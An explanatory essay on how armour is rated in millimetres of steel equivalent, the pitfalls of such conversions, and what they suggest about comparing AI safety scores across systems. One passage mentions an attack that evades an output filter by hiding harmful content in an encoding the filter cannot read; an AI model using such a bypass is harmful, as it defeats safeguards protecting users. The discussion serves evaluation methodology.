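# Steel-equivalent armour ratings and the comparability of AI safety scores

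## What does a rating in millimetres of steel mean, and why did it outlast steel armour?

Rolled homogeneous armour (RHA) is steel plate of a single composition, hot-rolled to a military specification. It was commonly the main protection on tanks until after the Second World War. Modern tanks carry layers of steel, ceramics, rubber, air and sometimes explosive, but people still rate this armour in millimetres of RHA. A rating of 500 mm, called the armour's steel equivalent, means that the armour, whatever its real thickness and contents, would stop a given projectile about as well as 500 mm of RHA.

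People who test artificial intelligence (AI) systems also want to compare the safety of systems that work in quite different ways, but they have no common reference equivalent to standard steel. Armour is a useful precedent because its engineers have kept the same reference even though armour materials have almost completely changed.

### The unit and the steel behind it

The same unit applies to weapons. A projectile that can go through 500 mm of RHA has a penetration of 500 mm, and anyone can compare that figure with the rating of the armour it might hit.

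Neither figure means much without a stated threat, which in armour testing is the type of projectile the armour has to stop. The US National Research Council's *Fundamentals of Lightweight Armor Systems* (2011) states that the only way to compare the effectiveness of two armours is to test them against the same threat. The armour that performs better against one threat may perform worse against another.

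Weight comes in through two further quantities. Areal density is the mass of armour per unit of area covered. Mass effectiveness compares the areal density of the steel that stops a threat with that of the armour that stops the same threat:

mass effectiveness = areal density of RHA ÷ areal density of the armour

In an invented example, an armour package 600 mm deep weighs 2,000 kg per square metre and stops a projectile that 400 mm of RHA would only just stop, so its steel equivalent is 400 mm. An inch of steel weighs roughly 200 kg per square metre, so the matching plate would weigh about 3,150 kg per square metre, and the package has a mass effectiveness of about 1.6. The package is also 50% thicker than the plate. A reader who sees only the 400 mm rating cannot tell how the package compares with steel in weight or thickness.

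RHA, the standard steel, varies in composition and hardness. Silsby and Dietrich (2023), drawing on long careers at the US Army's ballistics laboratory, explain in *Fighting Vehicle Armor and Antiarmor Munitions* that the army buys RHA mainly by performance. The US specification limits carbon and certain harmful impurities, but each manufacturer otherwise declares its own recipe and has to keep to it. The government then fires set types of ammunition, now obsolete, at sample plates to check that they resist well enough. Hardness varies with thickness, from about 210 on the Brinell scale (a measure of resistance to denting) for the thickest test plate to 470 for the thinnest. Recipes also differ greatly between countries, and Germany has made its armour steel stronger over the years. A millimetre of RHA is therefore only a fair approximation of a fixed unit, and careful testers state which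 plate they used.

Some of this plate is made only for testing ammunition, and the US specification, *MIL-DTL-12560K (MR)*, designates it Class 3. Mills make it up to 12 inches (304.8 mm) thick, twice the limit for vehicle plate, and to tighter thickness tolerances. An earlier edition, EverySpec's *MIL-A-12560H* (1990), already covered plate both for combat vehicles and for testing the ammunition meant to defeat them. The army kept both uses in EverySpec's *MIL-DTL-12560K* (2013), which it amended as late as 2020.

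### Two threats, and the end of plain steel

Two kinds of weapon matter for tank ratings, and they get through armour in different ways.

A kinetic-energy projectile uses its motion to penetrate armour. Early ones were solid shot of hardened steel, which punched a hole without breaking up. The modern version is a long, thin rod of tungsten or uranium alloy. It strikes so fast that metal flows at the point of contact, and the rod wears away from the front as it sinks in. A longer rod therefore goes deeper. At the speeds of tank guns, between one and two kilometres a second, the strength of the armour still substantially affects the depth.

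A shaped charge is an explosive with a metal-lined hollow at the front. The explosion squeezes the lining into a thin jet of solid metal whose tip can exceed ten kilometres a second. The jet hits with such pressure that it and the armour both behave like fluids with no strength. Silsby and Dietrich call the common belief that the jet burns its way through a misconception. How deep the jet goes depends on its length and the densities of the two materials. Harder steel, which helps against a rod, makes little difference here. A shaped charge doesn't need a powerful gun to launch it, so a weapon that one soldier can carry may destroy a tank.

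People have rated weapons by the thickness of plate they can pierce since almost the first tanks. Those tanks had at most about 12 mm of good steel, enough to stop the small-arms fire of the First World War. In 1918 Germany introduced an anti-tank rifle that could pierce around 20 mm of armour at 200 metres and 15 mm at 300 metres, if the bullet struck squarely. Modern ratings take the same form, giving a thickness for a particular weapon, distance and angle.

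For the next quarter of a century designers responded to bigger guns with thicker plate. The shaped charge, which came into use during the Second World War, made this much harder to keep up, and long rods later made it harder still. Weight limited how much steel a tank could carry, so designers who wanted more protection had to get it from something else. Silsby and Dietrich put the ideal tank at under 50 tons, because of bridges and roads, and regard the 70 tons of the American M1 as about the practical maximum.

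One answer was to hang a thin plate some distance in front of the main armour. The plate can tilt or break a rod before it reaches the main armour, and it sets off a shaped charge too early, while the gap adds no weight. Another was to layer different materials. The MBT 70, a joint project of the United States and West Germany that never entered service, had glass tiles between heavy steel plates in its lower front. Glass changes volume under extreme pressure, and the hole around the shaped charge's jet opens and closes in a way that appears to make the jet destroy itself.

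Chobham armour is the best-known product of this period. A British government research centre on Chobham Lane in Chertsey developed it in the 1960s, and the name now also refers to ceramic tank armour in general. Its exact construction remains secret, but outsiders describe it as ceramic tiles in a metal framework, bonded to a backing plate and to elastic layers. The tiles are very hard, and their ragged cracking disturbs a shaped-charge jet, which must stay straight to work. An American delegation visited in July 1973, and the US Army's ballistics laboratory began adapting the armour that year. The first pilot M1 tanks with it left the factory in February 1978.

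Published estimates gave the early M1 a steel equivalent of about 350 mm against kinetic-energy projectiles and about 700 mm against shaped charges. The same armour has two ratings, so "the M1 had 700 mm of protection" is incomplete unless it also names the type of weapon. A statement of physical thickness, such as "this plate is 100 mm thick", needs no such addition.

Reactive armour is even less like plain steel. It consists of two slanted plates with a layer of explosive between them. A hit sets off the explosive, and the plates fly apart across the path of the attacking jet or rod, cutting up a jet and bending or breaking a rod. Engineers later found that an inert filling can also work, because a jet has enough energy to drive the plates. Since such armour protects by moving, its thickness at rest is a poor guide to how well it will protect.

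These changes turned the rating from a measurement of the armour into a comparison with a steel plate that is not on the tank. On a tank of plain steel, measuring the plate's thickness and allowing for its slope gave something close to the rating. The M1 is much larger on the outside than its predecessor, the M60, although the two crew compartments have about the same volume. Much of the extra bulk is armour with air inside it, so measuring its thickness no longer gives the rating. Somebody has to work out the equivalent thickness of steel by testing or calculation.

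### Why the unit stayed

The rating survived partly because steel armour never disappeared. Most armoured vehicles still have a basic structure of RHA, and by tonnage it remains the most important metal armour. In *The Mechanical Metallurgy of Armour Steels*, a report from Australia's defence research organisation, Cimpoeru calls armour steels "highly competitive armour materials". Silsby and Dietrich expect steel to remain the main material because of its cost. The tank with an all-steel front did disappear, but the reference material stayed in production and armies stayed familiar with it.

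Engineers calculate with the unit, which is the best-documented reason for keeping it. When an analyst knows little about an armour except its weight per square metre, Silsby and Dietrich suggest working out how thick a plate of RHA would weigh the same, then looking up how that plate performs. Data on RHA are comparatively easy to find, and the result serves as an estimate of the least protection the armour is likely to give. This method uses equivalence in weight because equivalence in protection hasn't been tested.

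Silsby and Dietrich recommend something similar for layered armour. The analyst treats each layer as a plate of RHA (or of another well-studied material) with the same weight, works out how much of the rod that plate would wear away, and goes on to the next layer with whatever is left. If the layers wear away the whole rod, the armour has stopped it. Silsby and Dietrich call the model "crude but effective" and expect its results to fall within 20 per cent of the real ones, though it ignores rods that snap or bounce off. They use it because no simple model built from first principles can predict the result for every combination of rod and target. Until one can, engineers need a material whose behaviour they already know from experiment, and Silsby and Dietrich consider the depth of a hole in very thick steel the most consistent measurement available.

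It also helps that defence laboratories can order steel plate made for testing, in whatever thickness they need. Silsby and Dietrich note that civilian researchers have to substitute a commercial alloy, 4340, for RHA. This alloy contains more carbon, so results reported against "steel" do not always refer to the same steel.

Other explanations are plausible, but they are inferences from how the unit works and not reasons that these engineers give:

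- Decades of firing results are in millimetres of RHA. A new unit would cut new results off from old ones, or force someone to convert the whole record.
- The unit puts attack and defence on one scale. A designer who expects a weapon with 600 mm of penetration can see at once that a 500 mm rating falls short, provided that the rating came from a threat of the same kind.
- A thickness of steel reveals nothing about what is inside the armour. An army or a manufacturer can claim 700 mm without mentioning ceramics.

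A steel-equivalent rating can be published without revealing the armour's design, which may be convenient when the design is secret. The M1's armour technology, for example, was still classified after some forty years of service. But the performance figures are often secret too. The National Research Council noted in 2011 that the US military buys its armour to classified performance specifications. Many of the steel equivalents in public circulation are therefore estimates by outsiders, who can publish a figure without testing the armour.

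Very little in this list concerns accuracy. Familiar data, a steady supply of plate and a shared scale would keep a unit in use even if it described modern armour rather badly. The unit's survival is good evidence that it is convenient, but its accuracy has to be checked on the test range.

### What would play the part of the steel in AI?

Testers usually compare AI systems with benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks or prompts with a rule for scoring the responses, such as counting the share of questions a system answers correctly. A common safety score is the attack success rate, the share of attempts to make a system misbehave that succeed under a stated attack, number of tries and scoring rule. The number of tries needs stating because an attacker who can try a hundred times has a better chance than one who can try once.

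AI systems differ in architecture, which here means everything about how a system is built, including the design of its network, whether it reasons step by step before it answers, and any tools and safety filters around it. Models that share an architecture and a training method form a model family. Comparing two models from one family is a little like comparing two thicknesses of the same plate, while comparing models from different families is closer to comparing steel with ceramic.

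Two chatbots could each have an attack success rate of 5 per cent on the same benchmark for different reasons. One has learned in training to refuse harmful requests. The other would answer many of them, but a separate filter reads each answer and blocks the harmful ones. The equal scores are accurate for that benchmark, but they do not show whether the two systems would remain equal under a different attack, such as one that hides the harmful content in a code the filter cannot read. The M1's armour rating doubled or halved with the weapon, which is a reason to check for a similar effect in AI systems by testing them directly.

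The parts of the armour rating carry over unevenly:

| Part of the rating | Armour | AI safety testing |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | A stated projectile, at a stated speed and angle | A stated misuse or attack, with a number of tries |
| Outcome | The projectile gets through or it does not | The system misbehaves or it does not, under a scoring rule |
| Reference | RHA | Possibly an unchanging benchmark, or a reference model against which to grade others |
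| Amount | Thickness in millimetres | No obvious counterpart |

The threat translates easily, at least on paper, but the amount is harder to translate. The natural candidate, an attack success rate, is a raw result like the share of shots that get through armour, not a steel equivalent. An armour tester converts a raw result into an equivalent by finding the thickness of RHA that would have done equally well. That works because steel comes in every thickness, and thicker steel protects better. A reference model has no thickness, so someone would have to choose what to vary, whether the model's size, the amount of its safety training or the strength of the attack it can withstand, and then show that more of it reliably means more safety.

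A deeper difference is that a steel equivalent stands for a physical quantity, while a safety score depends on what somebody decides to count as safety. If two laboratories measure the same plate and the same hole and disagree, one of them has made a mistake or used different steel. Safety might mean refusing to help with crimes, telling the truth, or accepting correction from the people in charge. These can conflict with a system's ordinary usefulness. For example, a chatbot that refused every request would have an attack success rate of zero but would be useless.

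Armour engineers had to make choices of this kind too. One type of shell makes no hole in a plate but knocks a slab of metal off the inner face, which can kill the crew, and a rating based on holes would not count that damage. Body armour has to stop the bullet, but under the US standard that the National Research Council describes, the back of the armour also may not bulge more than 44 mm towards the wearer. In both cases, however, once the engineers had agreed on which harm mattered, they could find something to measure with a ruler. An AI tester who has settled on a definition of safety still has to write the prompts and decide which answers count as failures, and two competent testers may do that differently.

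## How is a composite's steel equivalent measured, and when does it mislead?

The most direct way to measure a steel equivalent is to fire the same kind of projectile at two targets. The first is a very thick block of steel, and the second is the armour with another thick block of steel behind it. Engineers call the depth of the hole in the second block the residual penetration. The steel equivalent is the difference between the two depths:

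steel equivalent = depth in bare steel − residual penetration

If a projectile goes 100 mm into bare steel but only 60 mm into the steel behind a ceramic tile, the tile is equivalent to 40 mm of steel. The hard parts are making sure that only the armour accounts for the difference between the two shots, and knowing whether the result would hold for a thicker tile or another projectile.

### A ceramic tile in front of a steel block

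By the late 1980s the US Army had a large stock of firing results for ceramic armour but no good way to compare the ceramics. *Alternative Test Methodology for Ballistic Performance Ranking of Armor Ceramics* (Woolsey, Mariano and Kokidko, 1989) explains that most of the results came from a layout known as "1-4-3", after the relative thicknesses of its three layers. The usual version had a quarter-inch steel cover, an inch of ceramic and three-quarters of an inch of metal at the rear. Testers measured the ballistic limit, roughly the speed at which a projectile just gets through the whole target.

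The targets used the same thickness of every ceramic, but ceramics differ in density. An inch of boron carbide weighs 13 pounds per square foot, and an inch of titanium diboride weighs 23. (One pound per square foot is about 4.9 kg per square metre.) A target with titanium diboride was therefore heavier, and ceramic made up more of its weight. In most of the targets, ceramic made up only 24 to 36 per cent of the weight, while more recent studies had put the best share at 50 per cent or more. The layout probably made every ceramic perform below its best, some more than others.

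Laboratories also used different rear plates, some of RHA and others of harder steels or a titanium alloy, and held the tiles in place in different ways. If one ceramic did better than another, the cause could be the ceramic, the metal behind it or the frame around it. Woolsey and colleagues call this dependence on armour design the "fundamental problem" with using ballistic limits to rank materials.

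Their replacement was a six-inch square tile fixed in a steel frame, without a cover plate, and clamped to a block of RHA four or five inches thick. The block was thick enough that its rear face should hardly affect the hole, and they checked this by looking for bulges at the back. They chose RHA because engineers understood it well and could easily get it, and because a real composite armour might contain similar metal. An aluminium block would have had to be extremely thick.

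They first fired small tungsten rods into bare steel at a range of speeds. The rods went deeper at higher speeds, and a fitted line accounted for 99.8% of the variation in depth (R² = 0.998). At the standard test speed of about 1.5 km per second, the line gave a depth of 2.700 inches (69 mm), which is the baseline for a rod with no ceramic in its way.

They then fired the same rods at tiles from a quarter of an inch to two inches thick, usually four or five tiles of each thickness. They left out any shot in which the rod struck at a tilt of more than three degrees, because a tilted rod penetrates less. To find the depth of each hole, they sawed the block open, measured the steel left beneath the hole and subtracted that from the block's thickness, because impact distorts the steel around the mouth of the hole. The rods' speed varied slightly between shots, so they used the baseline results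 to correct each depth by about a thousandth of an inch for every foot per second of variation.

Plotting residual penetration against areal density made it possible to compare ceramics at equal weight. Between about 15 and 30 pounds per square foot, the ceramics fell on separate lines. The rod went least deep into the steel behind titanium diboride, followed by boron carbide, silicon carbide and a 90 per cent pure grade of alumina (aluminium oxide). Earlier ballistic-limit tests had given much the same order but needed more shots. The agreement is reassuring, but both sets of tests used long rods, so it doesn't show that the order would hold for a different threat.

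The plot was less useful at its two ends. Below about 10 pounds per square foot, the rod overwhelmed every tile, and the materials performed similarly. At the heavy end, titanium diboride stopped the rod in one shot at 1.5 inches and in both shots at 2 inches, where some ceramic was left in front of the rod. Residual penetration is zero whether a tile barely stops the rod or stops it easily, so the test doesn't distinguish the two.

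### From depth to an exchange rate

Woolsey and colleagues ranked the ceramics by residual penetration and did not convert the results into steel. The conversion needs only their fitted lines and the weight of steel, which is about 40.8 pounds per square foot for every inch of thickness. For a tile in this test, mass effectiveness becomes:

mass effectiveness of the tile = weight of steel saved ÷ weight of the tile

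A value of 2 means that each pound of ceramic does the work of two pounds of steel.

The two fitted lines that make the most useful comparison are these, with depth in inches and areal density (A) in pounds per square foot:

- 90% alumina: residual penetration = 2.689 − 0.0443 × A
- Boron carbide: residual penetration = 2.128 − 0.0452 × A

For alumina at 25 pounds per square foot, the line gives a residual penetration of 1.58 inches. The bare-steel depth was 2.700 inches, so the tile saved 1.12 inches of steel. That much steel weighs 45.6 pounds per square foot, and dividing by 25 gives a mass effectiveness of about 1.8. The same steps give the other rows:

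| Ceramic | Areal density (lb/ft²) | Residual penetration (in) | Steel saved (in) | Weight of steel saved (lb/ft²) | Mass effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% alumina | 10 | 2.25 | 0.45 | 18.5 | 1.85 |
| 90% alumina | 25 | 1.58 | 1.12 | 45.6 | 1.83 |
| Boron carbide | 13 | 1.54 | 1.16 | 47.3 | 3.64 |
| Boron carbide | 26 | 0.95 | 1.75 | 71.3 | 2.74 |

In this range, an alumina tile replaces a nearly constant 1.8 times its weight in steel. But no single multiplier works for boron carbide. Applying the 3.64 measured on the lighter tile to the heavier one would predict a saving of 2.3 inches of steel, about a third more than the fitted line gives.

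The difference comes from where the two lines start, because their slopes are almost the same. Within the tested range, one more pound of either ceramic replaces about 1.8 more pounds of steel. But the alumina line, if extended back to zero weight, starts at almost exactly the bare-steel depth, while the boron carbide line starts more than half an inch lower. It is as though boron carbide came with a fixed bonus, which counts for a lot when spread over a light tile and for less over a heavy one. In numbers:

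- 90% alumina: mass effectiveness = 1.81 + 0.45 ÷ A
- Boron carbide: mass effectiveness = 1.84 + 23.3 ÷ A

The bonus cannot persist down to zero weight, because a tile that weighs nothing saves no steel. For a tile of 5 pounds per square foot, the boron carbide formula gives 6.5, which is not credible. The lightest boron carbide in the test weighed about 13 pounds per square foot, so there are no data to support the fitted line below that weight.

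The boron carbide line also fits its points less well, with an R² of 0.889 against 0.984 for alumina. The poorer fit probably doesn't explain the falling ratio, which drops by 0.9. An error of a tenth of an inch in the residual penetration would change the lighter tile's mass effectiveness by only about 0.3 and the heavier tile's by about 0.16. Silicon carbide's ratio also falls, from about 2.5 at 20 pounds per square foot to 2.2 at 30, though its line fits worst of the three.

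Mass effectiveness also depends on which materials are weighed. The figures above compare the tile with the steel it saved and ignore the steel that the rod still penetrated. An engineer could instead compare the combined weight of the tile and that remaining steel with the weight of the 2.700 inches of bare steel. Boron carbide's mass effectiveness then *rises* with the thicker tile, from about 1.45 to 1.70, because more of the total is ceramic. Both calculations are legitimate and use the same shots. On this evidence, a mass effectiveness quoted for "boron carbide" could range from 1.45 to 3.64, depending on the tile's thickness and whether the steel behind it counts.

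### Where the conversion works

The best evidence that one thickness can substitute for another comes from metals. *Ballistic Equivalent Thickness Analytical Theory for Ductile-Hole-Growth Metal Targets*, by Li, Yao and colleagues, covers plates that fail by stretching and flowing aside as a pointed projectile pushes through. It counts two plates as equivalent if the same projectile has the same ballistic limit against both.

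They took an existing formula for the ballistic limit, set it equal for two plates A and B, and solved for the thickness of B. The full solution still contains the density, length and nose shape of the projectile. But if the metal's inertia matters little compared with its strength, those terms cancel and leave a simple ratio:

thickness of B ÷ thickness of A = resistance of A ÷ resistance of B

Resistance here means how strongly the metal opposes the slow opening of a hole, and an engineer can calculate it from ordinary tests of strength and stiffness. On the scale that Li and colleagues use, one common aluminium alloy has a resistance of 1.12 and one of the weaker armour steels has 3.66. The formula therefore makes 100 mm of that aluminium equivalent to about 31 mm of that steel. Because the formula no longer includes the projectile's properties, this ratio should hold for any pointed projectile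 that keeps its shape.

To check the formula, Li and colleagues took from a public database of 1,084 ballistic limits the 584 in which a pointed armour-piercing projectile hit a plate head-on. They found 950 pairs of plates whose ballistic limits against the same projectile differed by less than 1 per cent. In 724 of these pairs both plates were aluminium. The formula predicted the ratio of their thicknesses with a mean error of 7.4 per cent, without being fitted to the data. A simple ratio of the metals' strengths, which engineers also use, had a mean error of 14.3 per cent on the same pairs.

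This is a good result, though a little less impressive than it sounds. One plate can appear in many pairs, so the 950 pairs are not 950 separate experiments. Aluminium alloys also resemble each other, and the second plate in a pair was on average only about 12 per cent thicker than the first.

For the 210 pairs of aluminium with steel, the mean error was 15.0 per cent when converting from aluminium to steel and 20.6 per cent the other way. The error was larger for the 16 pairs of steel with steel, though the paper gives inconsistent figures for it, ranging from 20.6 to 25.8 per cent. Li and colleagues are clear that their formula should not be used for those pairs. They attribute the larger error to very strong steel, which tends to fail differently. Heat builds up in a narrow band, the band softens, and the projectile shears out a plug of metal instead of opening a hole. Among the aluminium–steel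 pairs, the error was 4.3 per cent for one of the weaker steels and nearly 30 per cent for one of the strongest.

The pattern suggests that two armours convert well when they fail in the same way, and that sharing a material is not enough. The success is also narrow, because the formula assumes a projectile that stays rigid, whereas the long rods that tanks fire wear away as they penetrate, and ceramics crack.

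Nobody has a comparable formula for ceramics, so finding a ceramic's steel equivalent requires shooting at it. Rahbek and Johnsen (2015), in *Dynamic behaviour of ceramic armour systems*, a review for Norway's defence research establishment, find no clear correlation between a ceramic's properties in slow mechanical tests and its performance under fire. They give the example of sapphire, a single crystal of alumina, which is harder than ordinary alumina ceramic but protects less well. Sapphire breaks into fine fragments that a projectile can easily push aside, while the ordinary ceramic breaks into larger ones that wear the projectile down.

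### The same armour against another projectile

The early M1 had two ratings because it faced two different kinds of weapon, but a rating can also change between projectiles of the same kind. Boron carbide came second in the 1989 ranking and is the hardest of the common armour ceramics. But according to Rahbek and Johnsen, very high impact pressure breaks down its crystal structure and weakens it, which is a problem against fast armour-piercing projectiles. X-ray images reproduced by the National Research Council show two types of rifle bullet striking boron carbide plates. After 25 microseconds, one bullet had not yet got through and the other had started to come out of the back. The figures of 3.64 and 2.74 therefore apply to one rod at one speed and are not fixed properties of boron carbide like its density.

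A change of projectile can alter the order of the ratings as well as their size. Below the Turret Ring, a blog about tank armour, describes a symposium paper in which Stubberfield, Lynch and Wallis compared two designs of tungsten rod fired with the same propellant. The second design went 12 per cent less deep than the first into plain steel, but 17 per cent deeper when the steel had spaced armour in front of it. The blog's account is second-hand, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

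Suppose the first rod goes 100 mm into plain steel and 60 mm into the steel behind the spaced armour. By the reported percentages, the second rod would then go 88 mm into plain steel and about 70 mm into the steel behind the spaced armour. By the usual subtraction, the spaced armour is worth 40 mm of steel against the first rod and only 18 mm against the second.

Both weapons are long tungsten rods, so the usual precaution of giving separate ratings for kinetic-energy projectiles and shaped charges would not have revealed the problem. The result also makes it risky to compare a weapon's penetration in plain steel with an armour's rating. A buyer who chose between these rods by their penetration in plain steel would pick the worse one against spaced armour.

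### The rest of the target

The 1989 test gave every tile the same rear plate, which makes the ceramics comparable with each other. But it doesn't show how a tile would perform in a real vehicle, where the metal or fibre behind it is much thinner. In *Ballistic testing of armour grade ceramics*, Carton, of TNO, the Dutch organisation for applied research, raises this objection to residual-penetration tests in general. Carton adds that the results vary a lot from shot to shot and that testers seldom fire enough shots to average out the variation.

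A tile's performance also depends on what surrounds it. Rahbek and Johnsen report that a ceramic tile protects better if something grips its edges or covers its face, and that the strength of the bond between tile and cover matters too. All of these delay the break-up of the ceramic, so the projectile spends longer grinding against it. Woolsey and colleagues gripped the edges of their tiles but used no cover, so the same tile in a covered armour might well save more steel than it did in their test.

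Even armour made entirely of RHA can have a steel equivalent that differs from its thickness. *Terminal ballistics of 7.62 mm armour piercing projectiles*, a Cranfield University study, tested pairs of RHA plates with a gap between them and the front plate at an angle. The best arrangement had a front plate about half as thick as the rear one. Spacing and angling plates in this way is among the most weight-efficient forms of protection known, so two armours can contain the same weight of RHA and protect differently.

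A military standard for ranking ceramics reflects these limits. NPFC's *Ballistic Performance Ranking of Ceramic Armor Plates Against High Density Penetrators* (1993), now inactive, covers ceramics and other brittle materials, long rods of heavy alloy, and armour with a stiff backing. It leaves the testing of finished armour to other specifications, so a residual-penetration test helps an engineer choose a ceramic, but the armour built with it still needs its own firing test.

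### Which steel, and what counts as getting through

Every steel equivalent also depends on the steel used for comparison. Even RHA is harder in thin plates than in thick ones. Woolsey and colleagues avoided this problem because the US specification sets the same hardness range for four-inch and five-inch blocks, but it affects any rating that covers both thin and thick plate. The problem is old. *Tierberg Penetration Formula*, a page on the military-history website General Staff, describes the penetration curves of a designer at Krupp, the German arms maker. The plates got weaker in steps as they got thicker, so no simple formula could cover every thickness, and the true curve would have had jumps.

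The choice of reference steel alone could raise or lower an armour's rating by about a tenth. The data of Li and colleagues include two steels with RHA in their trade names, one with a resistance of 3.66 and the other with 4.07. By their formula, 100 mm of the stronger steel is equivalent to about 111 mm of the weaker.

Testers often have to build very thick targets by stacking thinner plates, as Zukas (1996) notes in *Effects Of Lamination And Spacing On Finite Thickness Plate Perforation*. A stack may not behave like a solid block of the same thickness, and thin plates may also be harder than thick ones. Two laboratories could therefore both report a depth "in steel" after shooting at quite different targets.

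Testers also have to decide what counts as penetration. A projectile can get stuck halfway out of the armour, or break up so that only some pieces come through. NavWeaps, a naval-weapons website, raises the question of how many pieces of a shattered projectile should have to pass through a plate to count as a penetration. In the American procedure that the National Research Council describes, testers put a thin "witness plate" behind the armour. They record a complete penetration if anything makes a hole right through the witness plate, and a partial one otherwise. Another country can reasonably use a different definition.

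Countries have done so. *Armor Penetration*, another page on the General Staff website, compares national figures for the same guns firing the same ammunition and finds "wildly different results" depending on who did the evaluation. Hobbyists wrote the page, and some of the difference may come from the test plates rather than the definitions. Either way, a reader who subtracts one country's armour rating from another country's penetration figure may get a number with little meaning.

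### Measures that do without steel

Testers can avoid several of these problems by reporting the armour's test result without converting it into steel. The oldest and most common result to report is the ballistic limit. Zook, Frank and Silsby (1992) define it as the impact speed a projectile needs to just get through a specific target at a stated angle, and call it the primary measure of the projectile's effectiveness against that target. Their handbook, *Terminal Ballistics Test and Analysis Guidelines for the Penetration Mechanics Branch*, was written for newcomers to the US Army's ballistics laboratory.

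In practice there is no sharp limit. Over a certain range of speeds, some shots get through and others don't, even when the conditions seem identical. Testers usually estimate V50, the speed at which either outcome is equally likely. They fire at slightly different speeds until at least two shots have got through and at least two have been stopped. They then average the speeds of the two slowest shots that got through and the two fastest that were stopped. For example, if the armour stopped shots at 840 and 850 metres per second and let through shots at 845 and 865, V50 would be 850.

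Soldiers need armour that works more than half the time, so the National Research Council also describes V0, the highest speed at which the armour should consistently stop the projectile. Armour passes against a threat if its V0 is above that threat's top speed. But V0 takes many shots to establish, and developers generally leave it until the last stages. A residual-penetration test is cheaper than measuring V50 or V0, presumably because each shot gives a depth and not just whether the projectile got through.

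A ballistic limit is reported with its projectile, target and angle, so a reader is less likely to mistake it for a general property of the armour. Woolsey and colleagues abandoned it for ranking ceramics because it applies to a complete target and gives little information about any one layer. It also provides no common scale, so a limit of 850 metres per second against one bullet and 700 against another can't be added, averaged or turned into a single rating.

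Buyers often need something simpler, such as a pass level. The US National Institute of Justice publishes a body armour standard with five levels, each defined by the bullets the armour has to stop and their impact speeds. NATO has a similar standard for armoured vehicles, STANAG 4569. A pass level is a smaller claim than a steel equivalent, because it means only that the armour stopped the named threats under the stated conditions. It doesn't show by what margin the armour stopped them or how it would perform against other threats.

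A higher body-armour level is not a harder test in every respect. According to the National Research Council, the bullet used at the highest level, Type IV, carries more than seven times the energy of the one used at the lowest, Type IIA. But Type IIA and Type III panels have to withstand six hits, while Type IV plates have to withstand only one. A Type IV plate has therefore passed a harder test of stopping power than a Type III plate, but it has not necessarily shown that it can withstand as many hits.

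TNO's residual-energy method, which Carton describes, measures the projectile instead of the hole. Testers fire an armour-piercing bullet at a bare ceramic tile, with nothing behind it, and the bullet goes through. High-speed video gives the speed of what comes out, and a soft trap catches the remains of the bullet's hard core so that the testers can weigh them. From mass and speed they calculate the core's kinetic energy before and after:

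ballistic efficiency = energy lost by the core ÷ energy of the core before impact

Carton used the method to test eight samples of silicon carbide from manufacturers in several countries, usually firing about four shots at each. In the first sample, the core arrived with 1,279 joules and left with 406, so the tile had taken 68 per cent of its energy. Corrected for weight, the figures for the eight samples ranged from 55 to 67 per cent. All eight were sold for armour, so the performance of a material can vary between samples even against a single type of bullet.

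The method needs no steel block and works on complete armours as well as bare tiles. It still depends on an exchange rate, because the tiles differed in weight and Carton scaled each result to a standard 25 kg per square metre by assuming that efficiency rises in proportion to weight. One sample had an uncorrected efficiency of 68 per cent, level with the best, but it was also the heaviest, and the correction lowered its efficiency to 60 per cent, in the middle of the ranking. The correction assumes that each kilogram of ceramic adds the same protection, which was nearly true of alumina in the 1989 test but not of boron carbide. Carton recommends comparing tiles of equal weight where possible and treats the correction as second best. The method also cannot rank armours that stop the bullet, because they leave no residual energy to measure.

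## When can one reference unit compare unlike things?

Any rating in a reference unit depends on an assumption like the one behind Carton's weight correction, and a little notation makes that assumption precise.

Suppose that a tester puts an amount q of some object through a test and gets the result g(q). The same test on an amount r of the reference gives f(r). The object's equivalent, E, is the amount of reference that gives the same result as the object:

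f(E) = g(q)

The exchange rate is E ÷ q, which for armour measured by weight is the mass effectiveness. A single rate is enough only if it stays the same for every quantity of the object, threat and test setup that matters to the person using the rating. As tiles got heavier, the rate stayed nearly the same for alumina but not for boron carbide.

Sometimes no single value of E exists. When a tile stops the rod outright, for example, the test gives only a minimum for E.

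Comparison is still possible when the exchange rate changes, but the change limits what a tester can publish. If the rate changes only with quantity, the tester can publish a curve instead of a single number. If it changes with the threat, each threat needs its own rating, as with the M1. If two objects swap ranks when the threat changes, no single scale can rank them correctly for both threats, because it can put them in only one order.

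Pharmacologists, educational testers and computer engineers have all run into this problem, and each field has its own rules for dealing with it.

### Parallel curves in drug and vaccine testing

Two batches of a vaccine can weigh the same and differ in effect, so laboratories measure a batch's strength by comparing it with a reference batch. They give both at several doses and plot the effect against the dose. The batch's relative potency is the dose of the reference divided by the dose of the batch that has the same effect, so a batch with a relative potency of 2 needs half the dose.

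This ratio is constant only if the two curves are identical except for a rescaling of the dose, according to *Comparison of null models for combination drug therapy*. On a logarithmic scale, where every doubling of the dose covers the same distance, rescaling moves a curve sideways without changing its shape, so the two curves are parallel. The usual S-shaped curves are parallel only if they are equally steep and level off at the same maximum. The paper calls this case "central but rare".

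In the following invented example, doubling the dose adds 10 points to the effect of the reference and of batch A, but 20 points to the effect of batch B:

| Dose | Effect of reference | Effect of batch A | Reference dose equivalent to A | Effect of batch B | Reference dose equivalent to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 30 | 40 | 4 | 30 | 2 |
| 4 | 40 | 50 | 8 | 50 | 8 |
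| 8 | 50 | 60 | 16 | 70 | 32 |

Batch A's curve runs parallel to the reference curve, and its relative potency is 2 at every dose. Batch B's curve crosses the reference curve at a dose of 2. Its relative potency is 0.5 at the lowest dose and 4 at the highest, so one careful laboratory could report that B is half as strong as the reference and another that it is four times as strong. The ranking of the batches also depends on the dose, since B is weaker than A at low doses and stronger at a dose of 8.

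Mixtures cause a further problem. Suppose a patient takes 4 units of B and 2 units of the reference. The 4 units of B are equivalent to 8 of the reference, for a total of 10. But a pharmacologist could instead convert the 2 units of the reference to 2 of B, for a total of 6 units of B, which are equivalent to 18 of the reference rather than 10. *Additive Dose Response Models* proves that the two methods always agree only if a dose and its equivalent are proportional, which again means one constant exchange rate. Adding up the steel equivalents of an armour's layers requires the same condition.

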